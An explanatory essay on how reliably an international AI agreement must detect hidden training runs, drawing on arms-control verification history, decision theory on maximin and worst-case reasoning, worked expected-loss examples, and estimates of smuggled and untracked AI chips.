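# Worst-case detection standards for AI agreements and what they cost

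## Verification standards and hidden training runs

Verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Most of what governments know about it comes from arms control, where they have counted missile silos by satellite, sealed containers of nuclear material and posted inspectors at factory gates. An agreement to limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, would need something similar. Developers produce these systems through training runs, long computations that adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. The computations take place in buildings full of chips, which look much the same whatever the chips are doing. A government that wanted to break the agreement could attempt a hidden run, which is a training run or comparable AI development that breaches the agreement and that the government conceals from the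 other parties.

One proposal for how reliably an AI agreement must detect hidden training runs is the worst-case standard. It assumes that any hidden frontier run could give its owner a decisive advantage, a lead that lets the owner dominate rivals before they can catch up or respond, and it requires detection reliable enough to match that danger, however improbable. The standard is related to maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Whether it makes sense depends partly on facts about AI and partly on older questions about what detection can deliver, which arms controllers argued over for decades.

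Verification has two parts that people often confuse. Monitoring means collecting evidence, such as photographs, measurements, logs and interviews. Judging compliance means deciding whether the evidence amounts to a breach, which depends on the treaty's wording, the other side's explanation and, usually, politics. In the case of the Krasnoyarsk radar, the argument over compliance lasted six years after monitoring had succeeded. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction deep in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward, and this one was far inland. Nobody disputed the photographs. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, while the Reagan administration called it a violation. The Soviet foreign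 minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, finally conceded that it was a violation in 1989.

The same problem could easily arise under an AI agreement. If a data centre drew far more electricity than its owner had led inspectors to expect, the cause could be a forbidden training run or a surge in customers using an existing model.

### The four parts of a standard

To say that a monitoring system must "catch cheating" settles very little. A standard that inspectors can plan for specifies four things: the size of the violation they must catch; the detection probability, which is the chance of discovering a violation of that size; the time within which discovery must come; and the false-alarm rate that the parties will tolerate, a false alarm being a finding that points to a violation where there is none. An AI version might demand a 90% chance of discovering, within three months of its start, any run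 above a stated amount of computation, with no more than one false alarm in twenty yearly reviews. (The figures are invented.)

A verification standard needs a detection probability, a false alarm rate, a time limit and a minimum size of violation. If any one is missing, the others lose most of their meaning. A monitor who accuses everybody every month has a detection probability of 100%, but also accuses everyone who complied. With unlimited time, a monitor may well learn of a hidden run from the product that comes out of it, which is too late for a rival who needed to react earlier. Without a minimum size, a single unreported chip counts as much as a warehouse of them.

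### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

The American debate over verifying nuclear treaties was mainly about how large a violation had to be detected and how soon. The SALT agreements of the 1970s, which capped long-range missiles and bombers, relied on national technical means, the satellites and other intelligence methods that a state uses without the inspected state's cooperation. The parties promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. US officials called this verification "adequate", though nobody claimed it would reveal every breach. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, told the Senate in 1979 that "adequate" meant the United States had to be able to identify evasion large enough to pose a significant risk, in time to mount a sufficient response.

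SALT II shows why scale mattered. The treaty set an initial ceiling of 2,400 strategic launchers on each side, so ten hidden missiles would have added less than half a percent to the Soviet force. A monitoring system could miss them and still be adequate, because no American president would have had to change anything in response.

Critics thought that the word "adequate" excused too much, and the Reagan administration replaced it with "effective". Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator advising the administration on arms control, gave the best-known definition in 1988, when he spoke to the Senate about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He said that if the other side went beyond the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect this in time to respond effectively and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

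This standard differs less from Brown's than the change of adjective suggests. Both men required that violations that matter be detected in time for a response, and neither gave a detection probability or a false-alarm rate. The access that the parties granted changed much more. The INF Treaty, which abolished a whole class of ground-launched missiles, provided for short-notice inspections and for resident inspectors at the gates of a missile factory in each country. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker, defending the later START treaty on strategic weapons, said that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations, even where they posed no immediate risk.

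Nitze's definition depends mostly on the phrase "militarily significant", which takes judgement to apply. One could at least count missiles and ask how many extra ones would alter the balance. The worst-case standard keeps the form of Nitze's test but removes the judgement by treating every hidden frontier run as significant.

### A standard in numbers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, comes closest to specifying all four parts. The aim in its 1972 model agreement is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and the agency then set figures for "timely" and "significant". A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. The agency based the timeliness goal on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts.

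| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | one month |
| Highly enriched uranium, fresh | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |

For the most sensitive material, the agency has traditionally aimed for a detection probability of 90 to 95%, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%.

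These figures are open to dispute. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued in 1995 that a competent designer needs far less than 8 kg of plutonium, and that the agency should cut its quantities about eightfold. The one-month goal is also lenient, since the agency itself estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days. Still, publishing a number lets critics challenge it, which they can't do with a standard as vague as "adequate".

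The numbers also show how the parts of a standard pull against one another. Inspectors at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, compare what went in with what came out. Every measurement has some error, so the books never balance exactly, even at an honest plant. Call the typical size of the discrepancy σ (one standard deviation). If the inspectors want false alarms in only 5% of cases, they must ignore any apparent loss below about 1.645σ. To catch a real diversion 95% of the time, the true loss has to lie another 1.645σ above that line. The smallest loss that meets both demands is therefore

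(1.645 + 1.645) × σ ≈ 3.3σ.

If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's plant at Rokkasho, and its yearly error is 1%, then σ is 80 kg. The smallest loss that a yearly balance would reliably reveal is about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% raises this to about 318 kg. With the same instruments, fewer false alarms therefore mean either a lower detection probability or a larger violation that goes unseen. Avoiding this trade-off requires better evidence, and at large plants the agency has added cameras, seals and more frequent stocktaking.

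All of this concerns material that a state has declared. Iraq spent the 1980s building a secret enrichment programme, partly at Tuwaitha, where agency inspectors regularly visited other buildings to check declared material. They learned the programme's extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples. But the agency has no equally simple figure for the chance of finding an undeclared plant. A detection standard for what parties declare under an AI agreement would likewise not give the chance of finding a hidden training run.

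### Training compute and the two ways to break a limit

Most proposals to limit AI development would limit computation, or "compute", because it is the input that outsiders have the best chance of measuring. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For language models, it is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

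Chips used for training differ in speed, so analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip launched in 2022. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training, and large runs achieve perhaps 40% of that in practice. At 40%, 100,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, and 10,000 would need more than nine months. A cheater could therefore use a large site for a short time or a smaller site for a long time, and the time limit in a detection standard affects these two options differently.

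Conversion to H100-equivalents is only approximate. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same peak speed as the H100, but its larger and faster memory makes it better at some jobs. This matters because the H200 was still the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence in November 2026, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

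A compute threshold is the amount of computation, or of computing capacity, above which an agreement's rules apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set reporting duties at 10²⁶ operations for most models and, separately, for computing clusters with a peak capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. An inspector can check a cluster's capacity by counting its chips, but can work out the total computation used in a training run only from records of what the chips did. Each treaty proposal sets its own threshold, which determines how large a violation monitoring must catch.

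A party can exceed a limit on training runs in two ways. It can misuse chips that it has declared, by passing off a forbidden run as permitted work or by splitting it into pieces that each stay below the threshold. Monitors know where these chips are but need evidence of what they are computing. The party can also use chips that the others do not know about, such as chips that were smuggled, left out of a domestic factory's reports, or housed in an undeclared building. Monitors then have to find the site, using evidence from sales records, power supplies, satellites and informants. A high probability of detecting violations at declared data centres, which a party has reported and opened to monitoring, is very weak evidence that monitors would find an undeclared one.

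Renting computing power makes the two harder to tell apart. Four days before Bessent spoke, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. AsiaOne reported that the new restrictions covered overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. A party to an agreement could in principle also rent computing power abroad and carry out its hidden training run in a country that has not signed the agreement.

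### Where US–China diplomacy stands

The United States and China are the two states whose participation matters most, and as of early December 2026 no publicly known binding agreement between them limits AI development. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to make the dialogue a standing exchange on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House called the exchange a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

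Neither arrangement is verification. An incident channel carries only what a government chooses to report, and it is unclear what governments should report. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line. Bessent's stated aims for the dialogue were also modest. He expects an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

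When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks together and to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In a single sentence quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", so it is also unclear what would count as a violation.

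No public account of the separate AI dialogue had appeared by 4 December, so it is unconfirmed whether it took place in November. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as set for that month. A Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as the 27th. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A treaty is a more distant prospect. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in a Straits Times article published before the Shenzhen meeting.

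## The worst-case rule and what it asks of detection

If the United States and China did negotiate limits on AI development, they would have to settle how reliably monitors must detect hidden runs. The argument for the worst-case standard has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A hidden run might give its owner a decisive advantage.
2. If it did, the other parties could not reverse the loss.
3. Nobody can estimate the probability of this happening.
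4. The parties should therefore set the detection standard as if any hidden run would be decisive.

It is easy to accept that a hidden run might be decisive, because that only requires it to be possible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogues 28 ways of checking that parties keep to limits on AI research, has a separate group of methods for covert projects that continue prohibited development. But attempting a secret project is far from gaining a lead that rivals can't close. How often an attempt would produce such a lead is a factual question about AI, and the argument for the worst-case rule, if it works, doesn't depend on the answer.

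Irreversibility nearly follows from the definition of a decisive advantage, because rivals who cannot catch up or respond in time cannot undo it either. An American president who learned late of ten hidden Soviet missiles could have built more missiles, but learning late of a decisive training run would be useless. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues on similar grounds that agreements about such a high-stakes technology must include verification, meaning processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. That definition doesn't specify how much confidence is enough, which the worst-case standard attempts to do.

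The premise about probability draws on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people can measure the chances, and uncertainty, where they cannot. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, defends the distinction and applies it to AI. He asks whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for choosing among them. The chances are at least as hard to estimate for hidden runs, because no state has yet broken an AI treaty and there is no record of how often cheating benefits the state that does it.

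Sunstein also describes a middle case, which he calls bounded uncertainty, where regulators might know only that the probability of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5%. He thinks this is much more common in regulation than complete ignorance.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without a further rule for choosing when the probabilities are missing. The best-known candidate is maximin.

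### When maximin is reasonable

Maximin is well known largely because of the American philosopher John Rawls. In the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing their own place in it. He argued that their situation justified ranking the options by their worst outcomes alone. He illustrated the rule with a choice among three gambles. Two of them could pay $1,200 or more but could also lose $700 or $800. The third pays at least $500 and at most $800, so a person following maximin takes it.

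Rawls did not recommend this for ordinary decisions. He wrote that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty" and named three features, borrowed from the economist William Fellner, that make it plausible in special cases:

- The person choosing cannot know the likelihoods, or has only very insecure estimates.
- The person cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
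- The rejected options could lead to outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

The rule is most convincing when all of these hold to the highest degree.

A government worried about hidden runs can plausibly say that it doesn't know the likelihoods and could hardly accept domination by a rival. It can also cite Rawls's passing remark that distrust of probabilities is especially reasonable when a decision is fundamental and has to be justified to others. For example, a president who told the Senate that a hidden run had a 3% chance of being decisive would have to explain where the 3% came from.

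The condition about gains above a guaranteed minimum is much harder to meet. Verification requires access to secret facilities and can lead to accusations against parties that have complied, and governments care a great deal about both. More fundamentally, the people in Rawls's thought experiment can secure a tolerable minimum by choosing his principles, but a government that chooses a 99% detection probability secures none, because it may still miss the run that matters.

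Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, turned Rawls's conditions into a rule for public policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). In one of his examples, which Sunstein quotes, you choose between two options. With the first, you will either receive $100 or be shot, and with the second, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Most people who didn't know the odds would give up a possible extra $50 to avoid being shot. Gardiner concluded that when Rawls's conditions hold, governments should take precautions against the worst case. He added that the threat must be realistic, so that the rule doesn't apply to every imaginable disaster.

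*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle captures what people find sensible about precaution, even in the environmental cases he had in mind. It argues that an assortment of practices from navigation does better, and that these practices don't fall on a single scale from weak to strong. This is a useful warning for arms control, where "more precautionary" is too easily taken to mean "a higher detection probability", even though a faster response to a suspected breach is also a precaution.

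The restriction to realistic threats also reintroduces some judgement about probability because, as Sunstein points out, calling a threat unrealistic means saying that its probability is very low. A supporter of the worst-case standard who accepts Gardiner's restriction therefore needs some evidence that hidden runs could be decisive, even if nobody can put a figure on the probability.

Sunstein is more guarded about the rule than Gardiner. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), he called it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. He allowed that some conditions make it attractive. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then recommend the same precautions.

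In the later essay, Sunstein suggests that regulators who lack probabilities should ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what they would lose by guarding against it. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is less bad. That choice looks foolish if the difference between −5 and −6 is a minor inconvenience, since it gives up the chance of 15, but it looks much better if the difference is between life and death.

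Sunstein also describes a society that faces many potential catastrophes with unknown probabilities, along with other serious hazards that it knows are likely. If it spends whatever it takes to eliminate even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for a hazard with a 90% chance of occurring. A government that verifies an AI treaty also has to think about pandemics and nuclear weapons. He nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples.

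### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational even in the setting for which Rawls had proposed it. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he imagined a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there the next day, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, only the worst outcomes count, and death is worse than a dull job, so the New Yorker must stay, however safe the plane and however good the job. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street or drive over a bridge.

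Harsanyi attributed the problem to a failure of continuity. As the chance of a crash shrinks towards zero, its influence on the decision should shrink too. Under maximin, a one-in-a-billion chance of death counts as much as a one-in-two chance, and the risk stops counting only when the chance is zero.

An example that Rawls discussed shows the same difficulty. One option yields either 0 or n, and the other yields either 1/n or 1. If n is 1,000, following maximin means giving up a chance at 1,000 to guarantee at least 0.001. Rawls conceded that this is irrational for large enough n. He replied that such cases cannot arise in the choice of principles of justice, because the other principles he proposed would rule them out, but a government choosing a verification system has no comparable assurance.

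The job offer example bears on the worst-case standard even though far more is at stake in the survival of states. A larger loss is a good reason to give up more to avoid it, but it doesn't explain why the probability should stop mattering. Rawls said in 1974 that maximin was meant for large-scale questions and not for small ones. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He could easily rewrite his examples to involve hundreds of thousands of people, and he asked at what number of people the principles of morality were supposed to change.

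Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but only when maximising expected utility would lead to roughly the same ones. Maximising expected utility means weighting each outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the best average. On this view, maximin cannot justify a strict verification requirement unless expected losses also support it.

Harsanyi also denied that anyone can avoid using probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose you can choose between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if she loses. If you bet on her winning, you are acting as if her chance were at least one half. In the same way, he argued, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst possibility had a probability of one, or nearly one.

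Sunstein disagrees about what such choices prove. He says that an observer could also infer probabilities from the decisions of his two Labradors, but nobody would conclude that the dogs know the odds. For the same reason, he rejects the common complaint that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, because he thinks the complaint assumes that the probabilities are available. He accepts that a version of it could hold when the uncertainty is bounded and every probability in the range is small. If experts agree that the chance of a disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, spending without limit to prevent it is hard to defend.

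Harsanyi seems right on the narrower point. A government's choice of standard implies a probability, whether or not the government had any evidence for it, and critics can ask whether that probability is believable.

### What strict maximin would choose

There is a more basic problem with using maximin to defend strict verification. Applied literally, the rule does not favour a strict standard.

Suppose a government values the loss from a rival's decisive advantage at 1,000 units and can choose among three monitoring systems, with detection probabilities of 80%, 95% and 99%. To use them, it must give up 2, 6 and 30 units respectively, counting everything from inspectors' salaries to the exposure of its own secrets. (All figures are invented, and the units are arbitrary.) Under every system, the worst outcome is that the rival cheats, the monitors miss it, and the run proves decisive. This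 is much less likely at 99% than at 80%, but a government following maximin ignores its probability.

| Option | Cost of verification | Loss in the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 1,000 |
| 80% detection | 2 | 1,002 |
| 95% detection | 6 | 1,006 |
| 99% detection | 30 | 1,030 |

With no agreement, a rival might reach a decisive advantage openly, so the government could suffer the same loss without having paid for any verification. Strict maximin would then favour no agreement. Among agreements, it would favour the weakest, because that wastes the least money if everything goes wrong. One could reply that having no agreement risks a worse outcome, such as a careless race that ends in catastrophe for everybody. That might make some agreement preferable to none, but it would still give no reason to prefer 99% detection to 80%.

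Without costs, all three systems tie, so the strict standard still has no advantage. Comparing the second-worst outcomes, a refinement that Rawls considered for his theory of justice, does not break the tie, because any outcome that is possible at 99% detection is also possible at 80%. With costs included, the cheaper system comes out ahead in each comparison.

Only a system certain to detect a violation in time to prevent any harm would remove the worst outcome. The greatest possible loss would then be the cost of the system, so a government following maximin would pay up to 1,000 units for it. The same government would pay nothing to raise the probability of detection from 80% to 99.9%, but up to 1,000 units for the last tenth of a percentage point. Harsanyi criticized maximin for this failure of continuity.

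Monitors cannot offer certainty in any useful sense, because only a monitor who accuses everybody can be sure of missing nothing.

### Assuming the worst about probabilities

Supporters of strict verification need a rule under which moving from 80% to 99% counts as an improvement. They can get one by being pessimistic about probabilities instead of outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two grounds for worst-case thinking. One is ambiguity-aversion, the view that people who cannot assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk-avoidance, which means giving more weight to worse scenarios. Ambiguity-aversion fits the argument about hidden runs better, because that argument rests on the lack of sharp probabilities.

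In the usable version of the rule, the government sets each disputed probability to its worst value, calculates the expected loss (the average loss weighted by probability) under every option, and chooses the option with the smallest. Decision theorists call this maxmin expected utility, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it a formal foundation in 1989. The detection probability stays in the calculation, so better monitoring reduces the expected loss.

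For hidden runs, a simple formula is

loss = c × q × (1 − d) × 1000 + K.

Here c is the chance that the other side cheats, q is the chance that a hidden run would be decisive, and d is the chance of detecting the run, so 1 − d is the chance of missing it. K is the cost of verification, again 2, 6 or 30 units. The formula assumes that detection comes early enough to prevent the whole loss and, for simplicity, that c is fixed. In practice, a higher chance of being caught should deter some cheating, which would make strict monitoring more valuable than the example suggests.

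Suppose c and q are both 0.1. The chance that the rival attempts a run that would be decisive is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. A system with 80% detection would miss a fifth of such runs, which gives an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.2 × 1000 = 2. Adding the cost of 2 brings the total to 4. The next table gives the same calculation for all three systems under three sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | 80% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection | Best choice |
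|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1, q = 0.1 | 4 | 6.5 | 30.1 | 80% |
| c = 0.1, q = 1 | 22 | 11 | 31 | 95% |
| c = 1, q = 1 | 202 | 56 | 40 | 99% |

If the government treats any hidden run as decisive but still estimates a 10% chance of cheating, it should choose 95% detection. This is the worst-case standard as defined at the start, and in this example it doesn't require the strictest system. The government should choose 99% detection only if it also puts the chance of cheating above 60%, as the last row does by setting c to 1.

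The result depends on which probabilities the government sets to their worst values. Only the product of c and q matters in the formula. The best system is the one with 80% detection when that product is below about 0.027, the 95% system from there up to 0.6, and the 99% system above 0.6. If c is 0.1, the product can't exceed 0.1, so no evidence about how decisive hidden runs are could justify paying for 99%. The threshold for 99% is so high because going from 95% to 99% costs 24 units and removes only 4 percentage points of missed runs, while going from 80% to 95% costs 4 units and removes 15.

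Ignorance about AI is a reason for pessimism about q, which depends on how the technology develops and how quickly rivals could catch up, but not about c, which depends on the other government's intentions and what it stands to lose by cheating. Intelligence agencies have views on both, and they can learn from the record of earlier treaties. Setting c to 1 also makes it hard to explain why anyone would sign. If the rival is certain to cheat, the agreement restrains only the side that keeps it, and its main value is the inspections.

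These thresholds also put numbers on Harsanyi's claim that choices imply probabilities. A government that insists on 99% detection at these costs is acting as if there were at least a 60% chance that its rival will attempt a decisive hidden run. It may reply, as Sunstein would, that it has no such estimate. But if its analysts find 60% absurd, it should reconsider the standard or explain which of the other figures is wrong.

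Sunstein's question about what precaution costs gives some support to the 95% system. If the government pays for 95% detection and q turns out to be 0.1, its expected loss is 6.5 instead of 4. If it settles for 80% and q turns out to be 1, its expected loss is 22 instead of 11. Too little caution could therefore add 11 to the expected loss, more than four times the 2.5 that too much could add, and a government that has no idea which value of q is right could reasonably choose 95%. The same test counts against 99% unless cheating is very likely. With c at 0.1, insisting on 99% wastes 26.1 units if q is 0.1 and 20 units even if q is 1. If q is 0.1, having no monitoring at all would be better than 99%, with an expected loss of 10, provided that cheating did not become more common as a result (which it probably would).

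The worst value of q can also be below 1. Suppose experts could agree only that q lies between 0.02 and 0.2. The pessimistic choice is then 0.2, and with c at 0.1 the expected losses are 6, 7 and 30.2, so 80% detection is best again. Under bounded uncertainty, evidence about whether hidden runs could be decisive can therefore change the standard without producing a precise estimate, as long as it brings the upper end of the range below about 0.27. The worst-case standard rules this out because it fixes q at 1 whatever the evidence.

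The detection probability in the formula, d, depends on how a violator chooses to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats a regime's overall detection probability as roughly that of its weakest part, since a rational violator will take the route where discovery is least likely. This leaves aside practical obstacles on that route and the possibility of combining several small violations. Suppose a government spends 30 units on 99% detection at declared data centres but has only a 60% chance of finding an undeclared site. Its effective d is then about 60%. With c at 0.1 and q at 1, its expected loss is 40 + 30 = 70, compared with 20 + 2 = 22 if it spent 2 units and achieved 80% detection on every route.

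Assuming the worst is reasonable here because a monitor faces an opponent who looks for the weakest point, not because the monitor is ignorant. Rawls remarked that his principles are those a person would choose if an enemy were to assign him his place in society, though he did not think people should assume such an enemy. A monitor's opponent is real, and can choose where to hide the chips but cannot choose whether the resulting model is decisive. Expecting the cleverest evasion is therefore sound practice, but setting q to 1 needs a separate argument.

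The remaining number in the formula, the loss of 1,000, is as open to dispute as the probabilities. Someone who thinks domination by a rival would be ten times as bad should use 10,000, which changes the answer as much as a tenfold increase in c would. With c at 0.1 and q at 1, the expected losses become 202, 56 and 40, and 99% detection is best. Irreversibility matters here because a loss that lasts for generations should count for more than one that a country can repair. People who favour the strictest standard may be relying on the size of the loss more than on missing probabilities, in which case better evidence about q would do less to change their minds.

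The expected-loss formula has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that maximising expected utility may give implausible weight to small probabilities of astronomically good or bad outcomes, such as human extinction. If the loss in the formula is large enough, even a one-in-a-million chance of a decisive run justifies almost any inspection regime. If we assume the loss is infinite, the expected loss is infinite at 80%, 95% and 99%, so the formula can no longer rank the three systems.

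## Whether a hidden run could be decisive

The worst-case standard fixes q, the chance that a hidden run would be decisive, at 1. In practice a cheater would have to succeed at four things, which form a chain:

1. The party hides enough compute to develop a frontier capability.
2. The capability puts it ahead of everyone else, including developers who work openly.
3. The lead lasts long enough to be useful.
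4. The party turns the lead into dominance before its rivals respond.

The probability q is the product of the chances of the four links, where each chance assumes the earlier links have held, so q can be low even if every link is plausible. It is about 41% if each link has an 80% chance, and about 6% if each has a 50% chance. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of cheating, paying for more than 80% detection made sense only if q was above about 27%, which would take roughly 72% per link.

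### How much compute could a party hide?

The best evidence on chips that a foreign government cannot see comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock and about a third of China's.

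Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated this figure in two ways. One estimate starts from indictments and press reports about chips that left legitimate supply chains, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of them. Prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The researchers then subtracted some chips to account for false or overstated allegations and added others for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

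The other estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass vendors. Its median is about 700,000. The published figure combines the two estimates.

Any estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on the share that comes to light. The researchers assumed a share between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The known cases could therefore be anywhere from a small part of the total to most of it.

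Unlike these smugglers, a government trying to cheat on a treaty would have to gather chips that are now scattered among many buyers, and it would face a monitoring system built to find them. But it could hold back chips from its own factories. The smuggling estimate leaves out those chips, as well as computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad.

Global records leave room for hidden stocks too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch's researchers traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They attributed another 1.12 million to China in general, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Most of those owners presumably have nothing to hide, so the gap is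 better evidence of incomplete public records than of cheating.

Even the median smuggling estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough for a very large training run. If a government used them all for one run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, roughly 60 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* assumes more operations per chip, with 27 million chips performing about 3 × 10²⁹ in the same time. At that rate, 660,000 chips would perform about 7 × 10²⁷. The estimated smuggled total was also comparable to what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. The claim that a government could hide enough compute for a frontier run therefore looks strong, at least if "frontier" means the frontier of 2025.

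However, the AI frontier would have advanced by the time a treaty came into force. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has tried to model hidden development under an agreement in unusual detail. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed on 9 July, recommends slowing AI development so that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, does not arrive until 2040. Its central measure is a deal between the United States and China to control the supply of chips and monitor how developers use them.

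In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are doing AI research and development. One branch follows a hidden Chinese project with about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total, a figure the writers assumed for the story. The supplement on covert development estimates how many a competent Chinese effort could divert if it began a year before the deal. Its median is 1.5 million, which doesn't account for the chance of detection.

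The supplement's range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence. Applied to 200 million H100-equivalents, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million, which includes both figures. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be 3 million H100-equivalents, slightly above the top of the range. The project team calls its modelling a best guess, and its members had different intuitions about it.

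### Catching up with declared developers

A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would compete with declared developers who have 100 million, a disadvantage of 200 to 1. What could close the gap is algorithmic progress, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of f every year, the hidden project can match today's declared level after

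t = ln 200 / ln f years.

With f = 3, for example, the requirement falls by a factor of 3 in one year, 9 in two years and 81 in four, and the factor passes 200 shortly before the end of the fifth year. The table also gives the wait for 1.5 million and 6 million hidden chips. China would have 6 million if it hid 3% of the scenario's total.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 500,000 hidden | 1.5 million hidden | 6 million hidden |
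|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.8 years | 3.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 6 times | 3.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 16 times | 1.9 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 years |
| 60 times | 1.3 years | 1.0 years | 0.7 years |

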